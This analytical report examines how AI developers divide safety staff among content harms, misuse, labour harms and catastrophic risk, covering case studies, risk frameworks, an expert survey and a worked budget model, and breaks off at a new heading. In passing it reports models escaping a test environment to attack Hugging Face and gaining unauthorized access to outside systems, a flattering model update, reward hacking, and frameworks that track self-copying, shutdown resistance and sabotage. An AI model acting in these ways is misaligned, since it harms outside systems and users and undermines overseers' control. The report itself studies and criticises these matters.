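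It is also unclear how much xAI's content work increased, and if it hardly grew, it can't have displaced much other work. The company restricted image editing, advertised for safety staff, including people to detect abuse and protect children, and looked for a manager to deal with the police. But Siddiqui and colleagues found that American users could still make revealing pictures of real people in the Grok app after the announced change. In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform. *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reported that Virginia and Oregon sued in November. The scandal may have helped the business, since Grok's daily downloads were 72 percent higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part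 of December.

Anthropic is probably the best comparison, because it had no such scandal and SB 53 applies to it too. But it had a much larger safety staff than xAI, and by February it had Mythos-class models that needed stronger cyber safeguards. Its safety work on weapons and hacking would probably have grown faster than xAI's even without the scandal.

xAI's team is so small that the scandal can't have taken more than two or three people away from its work, though it may have influenced which specialists the company hired next. Later cards show no obvious retreat from other safety work. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has separate chapters on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons, and xAI has since promised broader testing and more outside evaluations. The test becomes less useful after November 2026, when xAI laid off around 60 people who worked on its image and video generator,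 as The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reports. A fall in content work after that could simply reflect a smaller product.

### The lawsuits over minors

The lawsuits over minors are harder to use because no single date separates the period before them from the period after. They were filed over two years, from the first case against Character.AI in October 2024 to the eight states' suits against OpenAI in October 2026.

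OpenAI's content work clearly grew during that time. The company added parental controls, and its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) has a section on mental health in which simulated users put pressure on the model. Four months later, the card for GPT-6 Astra had 51 pages on loss of control, so the lawsuits didn't stop that work, though they may have slowed it. OpenAI would have done more of this testing anyway, because models had become much better at acting on their own, but nobody outside the company can say how much more.

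The reported closure of the Preparedness team doesn't show whether content work displaced other work, because OpenAI disputes the closure and no account links it to the lawsuits. A good comparison company is also hard to find. Google settled alongside Character.AI, and Meta had its own cases. Anthropic was less exposed because it doesn't allow users under 18, but that policy means it would probably have divided its safety work differently from OpenAI even if nobody had sued.

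### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which raised concerns about cybersecurity and loss of control. The incident allows a test of the reverse claim, that such concerns crowd out work on everyday harms. If they do, OpenAI's content work should have suffered afterwards.

Content work didn't visibly suffer after the July incident. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August, reported tests of how GPT-6 Astra treats minors in the model's September system card, and listed two mental health benchmarks in the card for its next models. But OpenAI must have started preparing the August launch well before July, so the launch is weak evidence about what managers cut after the incident. System cards also wouldn't show a cut in moderators' hours.

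Work on the graver harm did increase. OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet its new security rules and devoted a lot of computing power to monitoring. But Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said the company had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. Although OpenAI had published many test results on loss of control, test results alone don't assess the overall risk.

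The incident may also have made the budget easier to expand, because OpenAI can sell cybersecurity. On the day OpenAI launched Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, led a separate session on the model's cyber abilities, and Dotan and colleagues describe its chief executive, Sam Altman, as promoting them to customers. Work that brings in revenue doesn't have to take staff from content moderation. But it makes safety work harder to count, since an engineer who builds a security product for electricity companies isn't necessarily making OpenAI's own models safer.

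No large developer can serve as an unaffected comparison. Anthropic found that its own models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems, and customers and politicians questioned the whole industry. If every company did more cybersecurity work after July, comparing two of them would hide most of the effect.

### Testimony about reassigned staff

An employee could show that content work displaced other work in one case by describing how a manager moved her from weapons testing to content moderation. No such account seems to be public.

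The closest case comes from Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer. He alleges that the company fired him in September 2025 before he could give its leaders a planned presentation on safety, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026), citing TechCrunch's reading of the complaint, reports that Kim worried Grok could encourage discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. It also reports that he worked on Grok's political bias and discriminatory tendencies after it compared itself to Hitler in 2025.

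These reports don't mention Kim dropping other work, and he was already concerned about discrimination. If he would otherwise have spent that time on weapons, the crowding out was limited to one engineer. His main complaint is that xAI didn't prioritize safety at all.

Other former xAI employees describe a shift toward sexual material for a different purpose. The company had told several teams to skip such material when labeling data so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025, xAI had changed that rule, and some staff were training Grok on explicit conversations. xAI warned them in a waiver that the material could be traumatizing. Counting these workers as content moderators would mistake product development for work to prevent harm, and would overlook a new harm to the workers themselves.

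The better-documented cases, such as Jan Leike's complaint about OpenAI and Anthropic's recent staff transfers, concern competition between safety and product development.

### Whether talk of catastrophe displaces everyday work

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, run between February and June 2024, are the most careful test of whether talk of catastrophe distracts people. Each group that was given something to read saw five headlines with short introductions. ChatGPT had rewritten these in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content differed.

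The one sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where the rating for the impact of immediate harms was lower by only 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The researchers had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many, a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. In the third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which was indistinguishable from zero.

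In the first experiment, people who had read about existential risk also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. The third experiment found a weaker effect that was not statistically significant after the correction.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from Hoes and Gilardi's study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the study's main results come from separate ratings of each harm, which let participants worry more about everything without giving anything up. A closer test would show managers the same headlines and ask them to divide 100 staff among several harms.

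*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites researchers who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. This could happen even if the public stays worried about those harms. But Swoboda and colleagues note that companies have recently expressed strong concern about immediate harms that affect their brands.

The best evidence for the mirror claim concerns what companies research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, written from January 2020 to March 2025 at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It credits each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors. Corporate safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while attention to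 bias declined.

Only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with areas of AI use that Strauss and colleagues consider high-risk, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. The companies produced the equivalent of eight papers on misinformation, six on behavioral problems such as flattery, and none on addiction or relationships with chatbots. The researchers blame commercial incentives and an "x-risk" (existential risk) ideology that treats the model itself as the danger and neglects how people use it.

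The study's evidence of neglect is more convincing than its evidence for the cause. The universities had weaker commercial motives, yet only 6 percent of their papers dealt with the same areas. Strauss and colleagues reply that the ideology spread to universities too, which may be true but makes their explanation harder to test. Their categories also overlap. Strauss and colleagues count research on reward hacking, in which a model scores well on its training signal without doing the intended task, among the neglected behavioral risks, but people who fear loss of control also study it.

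Like other publication counts, this one misses most moderation work. The researchers found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their collection, although the companies were certainly filtering chatbots during those years. Judging by the titles, two are about Google's advertisements and one is about open-source software projects. Google DeepMind may also have published less to protect its competitive position.

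The 4 percent is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, not just their safety papers. Safety and reliability made up about 16 percent of the total. Most of the rest was ordinary research on building and using AI, which takes far more of the companies' research effort than catastrophic risk does.

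## Frameworks for ranking harms and what they leave out

Whether a company does too little about misinformation or too much about weapons depends on how those harms rank against each other. Companies, governments and standards bodies have published many prioritization frameworks, which are rules for deciding which harms get attention first or how much attention each gets. Most can rank harms of the same kind, but few help a manager choose between different kinds.

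Imagine a company whose chatbot causes four problems:

- Content: it insults a million users a year.
- Misuse: fraudsters use it to steal $1,000 each from 5,000 people a year.
- Labor: 40 contractors who label violent text for its filters develop lasting trauma.
- Catastrophic risk: each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it helps someone kill 10,000 people.

### General risk standards

ISO 31000 is a guide from the International Organization for Standardization to managing any kind of risk, from fires to exchange rates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as advising organizations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood, then allocate effort in proportion to that expected harm.

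The attack has an expected toll of 10 deaths a year. To compare that with a million insults, the company has to decide how many insults are as bad as one death. If its answer is 100,000, the two problems rank equally, and if its answer is higher, the attack comes first. ISO 31000 leaves such judgments to the organization. It also defines risk by the effect on the organization's own objectives, so a company that cares only about profit could follow the guide and still put the contractors last.

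Proportional effort is one of the few rules for how much effort to give each risk, but it is crude. If the attack counts for three times as much harm as the insults, the rule assigns 75% of the staff to the attack and 25% to the insults. That split is best if returns are logarithmic, but under the square-root model used earlier, the best split is 90/10. The rule also doesn't account for whether anyone knows how to reduce a risk, so it can assign most of the staff to a problem they can do nothing about.

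The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. NIST accepts that organizations have limited resources and have to triage. It tells them to consider impact, likelihood, and the resources and methods available, but doesn't prescribe how much risk to tolerate. Its 2024 supplement on generative AI lists 12 risks alphabetically, including both hateful content and help with weapons, but not job loss.

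ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is a standard for how organizations manage AI. It requires an organization to assess risks, consider the effects on individuals and society, and provide the resources its system needs. Auditors can certify that it does. Anthropic (2026) reports on its transparency hub that it has met the standard, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on this standard and NIST's. A certificate is evidence that a company has a procedure, but two certified companies could rank the four problems in opposite orders.

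### Severity under human rights principles

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, start from harm to people instead of a company's objectives. A company that can't address every harm at once should begin with the most severe. It judges severity by scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediability (whether anything can restore the victims to their earlier position). Likelihood matters too, but a company may put a grave but unlikely harm ahead of a mild, common one.

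By these criteria, the 40 contractors probably come before the fraud victims, despite their small number, because trauma is harder to reverse than a $1,000 loss that a bank can refund. The attack would come first if the company took the 1 in 1,000 estimate seriously, and the insults would come last.

The principles also cover harm linked to a company through its suppliers, so they apply to the contractors even though another firm employs them. They are less useful for people who lose their jobs to AI, because human rights law protects workers from unfair treatment but doesn't guarantee anyone a particular job. They contain no rule for dividing a budget, but under them a company can't offset a failure to respect people's rights with good works elsewhere, so research on vaccines would not make up for leaving the contractors without counseling.

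### Severity and prevalence scores

Trust and safety teams mostly rank content. Their standard measure is prevalence, the share of what people see that breaks the rules. Facebook estimated that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 content views in the third quarter of 2020 were of hate speech. Teams combine prevalence with severity, so a threat of violence gets a faster response than a rude word. In late 2020, Facebook began sorting its queue for human reviewers by how severe each post was, how fast it was spreading and how likely it was to break the rules.

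These scores are useful because they correct for the attention that a single shocking example attracts, provided that people also look at the absolute numbers. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning. That is a small share, but on a service with 100 million weekly users it would be 150,000 people every week.

These frameworks work badly for the other problems on the list. Harm to the contractors isn't content, so it never gets a score. The attack has a prevalence of zero until the year it happens. A manager who moved from a social network to an AI company and kept using the same charts would see the insults clearly but mostly miss the risk of an attack.

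### What developers' own frameworks admit

The largest developers have frameworks designed for exactly the risks that prevalence misses. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is for "severe harm", meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A capability gets the closest tracking if the risk meets five criteria:

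- Plausible: OpenAI can identify how the capability would lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests of the model can track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the threshold above.
- Net new: people couldn't do the same thing, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it.

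Three categories meet all five criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI keeps a second list, for research, of capabilities it thinks could become severe risks but doesn't yet understand well enough to track in the same way. These include a model's ability to copy itself and to resist shutdown.

Three of the four problems at the imaginary company would fail the severity test. The fourth, mass unemployment, might pass. The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs in the Burning Glass estimate, at an assumed $70,000 each, would come to $105 billion in lost pay a year, or $210 billion over two years. If AI caused the whole gap, that could count as hundreds of billions in damage. But a slow decline in hiring would probably fail the last criterion, because people don't feel it all at once and governments can respond. A sudden disaster is therefore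 more likely to meet the criteria than a gradual one of the same size.

OpenAI set a high threshold so that the gravest risks get attention "commensurate with their magnitude", but it doesn't specify how much staff or money that means. It doesn't claim that lesser harms are unimportant, and it handles many of them elsewhere.

A threshold can still force a company to put resources into safety. If a model reaches the framework's High level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before release, and at the Critical level it needs them during development as well. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after Astra seemed close to Critical for cyberattacks, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging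 Face breach*, puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent of computing power, a figure nobody could have predicted from the framework.

The 2025 version is also out of date by OpenAI's own standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, and on September 1 its *Path to Astra* announced the first Critical model and linked to the 2025 update.

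Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is narrower still. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. It deals only with catastrophic risks, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It has four thresholds:

- A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
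- A model can replace the few experts who could design new ones.
- People rely on a model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- A model can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone, because it thinks a developer that paused while others carried on could leave the world less safe.

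Anthropic's policy comes closer than OpenAI's to addressing resources. It requires a designated officer to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources", though it sets no amount. Anthropic also has to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it hopes will help with work that is otherwise "challenging to appropriately prioritize and resource". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by a person who helped develop such policies in 2023, lists making companies work urgently on reducing risk as the first of their original goals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the roadmap and the regular risk reports as gains in transparency, but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own reporting.

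Anthropic addresses other harms in separate documents. Its usage policy and its research on societal effects cover subjects such as discrimination, child safety and elections. Anthropic lists these subjects on its transparency hub without ranking them. Its vendor code sets labor and human rights requirements for suppliers.

A company may delay a release over a harm that its framework doesn't list separately. Anthropic delayed the first Mythos-class models because of concerns about hacking, which has no threshold of its own in the company's current policy.

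Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works in much the same way. Its third version, from September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research, and also covers models that might undermine human control. Reaching a level triggers a review of safeguards. Like the other two, it includes no figures for staff or spending.

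### The European list

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, lists four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the code use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is backed by fines. They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include hateful content and threats to economic security.

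So the code covers more kinds of harm than any developer's voluntary framework. It is also the most explicit about budgets, since it requires companies to give the people managing systemic risk appropriate staff, money and computing power. But companies again decide what "appropriate" means, and the code covers the four named risks in far more detail than the rest.

The evaluation group METR (2025) has published a template based mainly on the code. A developer identifies the systemic risks, analyzes them, and decides whether they are acceptable. The developer doesn't have to compare one risk with another, so a company could find both its cyber risk and its manipulation risk acceptable without considering which one to assign its next engineer to.

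### How persuasion moved between lists

A model that could change the beliefs of millions of people might swing an election, or it might only give spammers another tool. The frameworks differ on whether this capability counts as a severe risk or as ordinary misuse.

In OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, persuasion was one of four tracked categories, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. Each had levels from low to critical, and OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards on. When OpenAI rated GPT-4o in 2024, the model scored above low only in persuasion.

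In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework because the risk didn't fit the framework's criteria for severe harm and many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) presented this as the company no longer seeing mass manipulation as a critical risk. That is a little unfair, since OpenAI kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning and continued to investigate influence operations. But responsibility for persuasion had moved from people who test models before release to people who write rules and close accounts afterwards. Under the old framework, a bad test result could have stopped a launch, which an investigator who finds a network of fake accounts normally can't do.

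The move had lasting effects on who is in charge. When OpenAI denied disbanding the Preparedness team, it described to TNW research leaders for the three tracked categories but didn't mention one of the same rank for persuasion.

European law then brought persuasion back. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It also sets a far lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework, since a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses is enough. It describes three tiers of danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Much the same people probably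 still do the work under the new legal category.

| Framework | Where persuasion belongs | Who probably does the work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 version | Tracked category that could block a release | Testers of dangerous capabilities |
| OpenAI, 2025 version | Outside the framework | Policy writers and misuse investigators |
| OpenAI, legal framework of 2026 | Systemic risk without tiers | Misuse investigators, with compliance staff |
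| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No threshold | Usage policy staff |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Systemic risk | Testers and compliance staff |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 version | Critical capability level | Testers of dangerous capabilities |

OpenAI's reasoning is fairly strong for influence campaigns, which need accounts, money and an audience. A test of how well the model writes reveals little about any of those. The reasoning is weaker for manipulation in private conversations, where the model already has an audience. Ten days after OpenAI published the 2025 framework, it released the flattering GPT-4o update. The old persuasion tests probably wouldn't have caught that either, since they were about winning arguments and getting other people to do things. Neither list covered flattery, because it was not severe enough for one and did not break the rules on the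 other.

The differences also affect counts of system card pages by topic, because the same experiment on political persuasion could count as work on catastrophic risk at Google and as misuse prevention at OpenAI.

### The Delphi study of 24 risks

The frameworks disagree about how to rank harms. Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 independent experts from 37 countries how they rank them. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the other answers and the reasons for them, and may then revise their own. It had three rounds, and 214 experts completed all of them.

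The experts rated 24 risks, from toxic content to misaligned AI. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this once assuming that nobody adds new safeguards, and once assuming that companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

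These five risks had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

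The severity scores are so close that their order means little. The last column is more informative. Five risks stayed above 10 percent even with pragmatic safeguards: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm at 12 percent each; and concentration of power, and inequality and unemployment, at 11 percent each. Experts put unemployment in the same range as weapons, although only 3 percent of the largest companies name it as a risk. They were also less willing than OpenAI to set persuasion aside. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns, disinformation and influence ranked third, chosen by 22 percent.

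Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as frequencies. The 21.5 percent is an average of personal beliefs, with a confidence interval from 16.9 to 26.4, and the 10 percent line is only a convenient reference point. Specialists tend to give higher odds of extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records. Specialists who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, though for a much worse disaster, one killing at least about 800 million people.

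The scale also makes different kinds of harm hard to compare. If $100 billion in losses counts the same as a million deaths, each death counts as $100,000. US government agencies normally value preventing a death at more than $10 million, over a hundred times as much. One year of the lost pay calculated earlier would exceed $100 billion, so the 11 percent for unemployment may largely reflect financial losses, while the 12 percent for weapons may reflect deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent across kinds of harm.

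Even with safeguards, the experts gave all 24 risks, including toxic content, at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. Some may have had a specific disaster in mind, but they also had to spread 100 points over five boxes and may have been reluctant to leave one nearly empty. If so, the method most exaggerates the probability of the least likely catastrophes.

For setting a budget, the study's biggest omission is how much safety work would reduce each risk. The experts' estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was about ten percentage points lower under the pragmatic scenario, but they may have imagined different safeguards, and nobody asked what those would cost. A risk that starts high can also fall by more points. The study ranks dangers, so a company that followed the same order in its budget could spend heavily on problems that someone else is better able to solve.

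### The missing comparison

Does any published framework weigh content, misuse, labor and catastrophe against one another within a single budget? None of those described so far does.

| Framework | How it sets priorities | Kinds of harm | Guidance on spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | Likelihood and impact | Whatever the company includes | In proportion to expected harm |
| NIST | Likelihood, impact, available means | Most kinds, but not job loss in its list for generative AI | No amount |
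| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's own criteria | Whatever the company includes | The resources its system needs |
| UN Guiding Principles | Scale, scope, irremediability | Harms to human rights, including at suppliers | No amount |
| Platform scores | Severity and prevalence | Content, some misuse | No amount |
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Five criteria | Catastrophic | "Commensurate" attention |
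| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | Capability thresholds | Catastrophic | "Sufficient" resources |
| Google DeepMind | Capability levels | Catastrophic, manipulation | No amount |
| EU code of practice | Four named risks, then others | Mainly catastrophic, some content and misuse | "Appropriate" resources |

ISO 31000 comes closest to being an exception, because a company could use it to assess all four kinds of harm and assign staff based on the result. But the company would have to choose every weight itself, so the comparison would rest on its own judgment. The Delphi study rates all four kinds on one scale but doesn't address how to divide a budget among them.

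Other frameworks fall short in different ways. One from SCSP, an American think tank, lists example harms to health, essential services, human rights and democracy in one set of tables in its appendix. It is meant to help regulators decide which uses of AI have significant effects, not to help a company assign staff. *Understanding AI Harms*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, separates harms that have already occurred from those that are probable or speculative. That would help a manager avoid treating a lawsuit and a forecast as the same kind of evidence, but it doesn't settle which matters more.

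A single counterexample would refute the claim, and companies may well have internal documents that make the comparison. OpenAI's leaders, for instance, must have some way of choosing between protecting teenagers and stopping hackers, but they don't appear to have published it.

### Reasons to keep the lists apart

The gap may be deliberate. *Risk of What*, a paper on what should count as harm in AI safety, supports extending safety work from physical to psychological harm but not to systemic harms across society. It argues that including systemic harms would make engineers guard against so many undesirable outcomes that their methods for identifying and evaluating risks would be inadequate. This conflicts with Harding and Kirk-Giannini's wide definition of safety, but the two positions differ less in practice than they seem to, because an engineer can test a chatbot's effect on a suicidal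 user but can't run a similar test for its effect on the labor market.

Saeri and colleagues argue that concentrated power and unemployment belong to competition policy and labor protection more than to developers' safety teams. That is a good reason not to ask a biosecurity team to fix hiring, but it does little to justify leaving labor out of the company's budget altogether, since the company still chooses its own contractors.

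Uncertainty is probably the best argument for separate lists. A company can measure how often its chatbot insults people to within a fraction of a percent, but estimates of catastrophe can differ by a factor of ten or more, depending on whom the company asks and how it defines the disaster. In a single formula, that guess would outweigh every measurement. The expected toll of the imaginary attack would be 100 deaths a year if its chance were 1 in 100, but one death a year if its chance were 1 in 10,000. The contractors' place in the ranking would depend less on their condition than on which biosecurity expert the company had hired. A manager under commercial pressure could also choose the estimate that justified the cheapest plan.

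Fixed thresholds prevent some of this offsetting of one harm against good results elsewhere. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the company needs strong safeguards, even if it has a good record on hate speech. Similarly, under human rights principles, a large benefit to other people doesn't cancel the harm to the contractors.

But a company that keeps separate lists of harms still has to compare them when it assigns staff. Suppose the imaginary company has 100 people for harm work. The content team needs 40 to meet its prevalence target, the misuse team 30, the catastrophic risk team 45 to have "sufficient" resources, and the staff who check on contractors 10. Each figure may be reasonable under its own framework, but they add up to 125. Someone has to decide which teams will absorb the shortfall of 25, and none of the published frameworks includes a method for doing so.

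## Dividing a fixed safety budget: a worked example

A company whose teams need 125 people when it has only 100 could give each kind of harm a weight and look for the division of staff that does the most good. The weights in this example are invented, so the staff numbers aren't recommendations, but the example can help show which mistakes do the most harm.

Suppose a deployer has 100 safety staff. As in the earlier two-harm model, x people working on a harm bring a benefit of w√x. The weight w reflects both how bad the harm is and how much the company's own staff can do about it. Expert severity ratings could help estimate the first but not the second. The weights here are 3 for content moderation, 3 for misuse prevention, 1 for labor harms and 4 for catastrophic risk.

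### The best division

One more person on a harm adds about w/(2√x). As before, this amount has to be the same for every harm in the best division. Call it λ:

w/(2√x) = λ, so x = w²/(4λ²)

Staff numbers are therefore proportional to the squares of the weights. The squares are 9, 9, 1 and 16, which add up to 35. Content and misuse each get 9/35 of the staff, or about 26 people. Labor gets about 3 and catastrophic risk about 46 (the total is 101 because of rounding). The benefit is √(100 × 35), or 59.2.

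*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) considers a company that can spend money on making its AI fail less often or on keeping failures from causing harm. If both have diminishing returns, the company should divide its budget so that the last dollar spent on each reduces the expected loss by the same amount.

Labor gets so few people because squaring the weights exaggerates the differences between them. Labor has a quarter of the weight of catastrophic risk but a sixteenth of the staff. If returns were logarithmic, staff numbers would be proportional to the weights, and the division would be 27, 27, 9 and 36. That triples the labor team but is only 1.2 percent worse than the best division under the square-root formula.

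### A legal minimum and a commercial distortion

Suppose the company needs at least 40 people on content to meet its legal duties. It divides the other 60 the same way as before. Alternatively, suppose there is no minimum but the company follows its own incentives, with weights of 6 for content, 3 for misuse, 0 for labor and 2 for catastrophic risk. The table shows the value of every division under the original weights.

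| Division | Content | Misuse | Labor | Catastrophic | Benefit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 26 | 26 | 3 | 46 | 59.2 | – |
| Minimum of 40 on content | 40 | 21 | 2 | 37 | 58.5 | 1% |
| Minimum of 60 on content | 60 | 14 | 2 | 25 | 55.5 | 6% |
| Minimum of 80 on content | 80 | 7 | 1 | 12 | 49.6 | 16% |
| Company's own incentives | 73 | 18 | 0 | 8 | 50.0 | 15% |

The 40-person minimum moves 14 people to content, about nine of them from catastrophic risk. This is crowding out, but it reduces the total benefit very little. In the best division, the last person on every team adds about 0.30, so the first person who moves adds almost as much in the new job as in the old one. Later moves cause larger losses, because each person added to content contributes less than the one before, while the people leaving other teams would have contributed more. But even when content reaches 40,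 its last member adds 0.24, compared with 0.33 on the other teams. The company could make up the loss by hiring two more people.

The company that follows its own incentives is much further from the best division. By the original weights, its last person on content adds 0.18, while one more person on catastrophic risk would add 0.70 and the first person on labor would add 1.0. Its 100 people do only as much good as a well-divided staff of 71.

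A formula covers all such mistakes. If the right weights are w but the company acts on weights v, it gets this fraction of the best possible benefit:

(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + w₄v₄) / (|w| × |v|)

Here |w| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For the company's own incentives, the fraction is 35/(5.92 × 7), or 0.845. This is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. A cosine stays close to 1 while the angle is small, and doubling a small angle roughly quadruples the loss. The loss is therefore small when priorities are moderately wrong but large when they are badly wrong.

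### A classifier that serves two harms

Suppose one classifier catches both hate speech and scam messages, and everyone who improves it helps equally with both. Content and misuse then act like a single harm with a weight of 6. The best division puts 68 people on the classifier, 2 on labor and 30 on catastrophic risk, and the benefit rises to 72.8.

Catastrophic risk loses 16 people because their time is now better spent on the classifier, even though the company cares about catastrophic risk as much as before. The company could instead keep content and misuse protection at their old level, which now takes 26 people instead of 51, and move the rest to catastrophic risk. The benefit would then be 65.9, which is below the maximum but still higher than without the shared tool. A shared classifier can therefore move staff toward graver harms or away from them, depending on how managers use the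 time it saves.

OpenAI has a tool like this, and its uses extend beyond content and misuse. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an internal system called Safety Reasoner, which takes a written policy and checks whether content breaks it. Safety Reasoner is used on generated images and video. For biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out the relevant conversations for it to review. Staff can change the policy faster than they could retrain an ordinary classifier.

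The overlap isn't complete, because OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples can still outperform the tool on a particular risk. The tool also uses a lot of computing power. In some launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16 percent of the total, so a tool that saves staff may still leave the company short of computing power.

### Work that needs a minimum size

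Some work needs a minimum number of people. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five people working 40 hours each. A team of three would leave at least 48 hours uncovered every week.

Suppose labor work is useless with fewer than ten people, perhaps because the company has to audit contractors in several countries. The three people assigned to labor in the best division would then achieve nothing. Assigning ten people to labor would give a total benefit of 58.5, compared with 58.3 for assigning none, so the company should choose ten. If the work needed 12 people, the company would do better to drop it. That would be bad for the workers, but several companies that use the same contractors could share one audit team.

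Thresholds also make commercial distortions more dangerous. If work on catastrophic risk needs at least 20 people to achieve anything, the company with a legal minimum of 40 people on content still has enough, with 37. The company that follows its own incentives has only 8, who achieve nothing, so its loss rises from 15 to 35 percent.

### A company that buys its model

A bank that buys access to a model can't retrain it or test it for sabotage the way its developer can. European rules reflect this difference. The safety chapter of the code of practice was written on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have duties on systemic risk, according to a statement by its drafters on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

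The bank has more control over labor harms because it is the employer. Its weights might therefore be 3 for content, 3 for misuse, 3 for labor and 0.5 for catastrophic risk, so the bank would assign 33 people to each of the first three and one to the last. That one person could make sure nobody switches off the developer's safeguards and report suspicious use. If the bank copied the developer's division instead, it would lose about a quarter of the benefit.

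The bank can also limit the damage when the model fails. *Quantifying Automation Risk* defines expected loss as the chance of a failure, times the chance that the failure causes harm, times the severity of that harm. The bank has little influence over how likely the model is to fail, but it can make a failure less likely to cause harm by having a person approve large payments. This helps most where the AI acts with little supervision, because more of its failures would otherwise reach customers.

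### The cost of over-blocking

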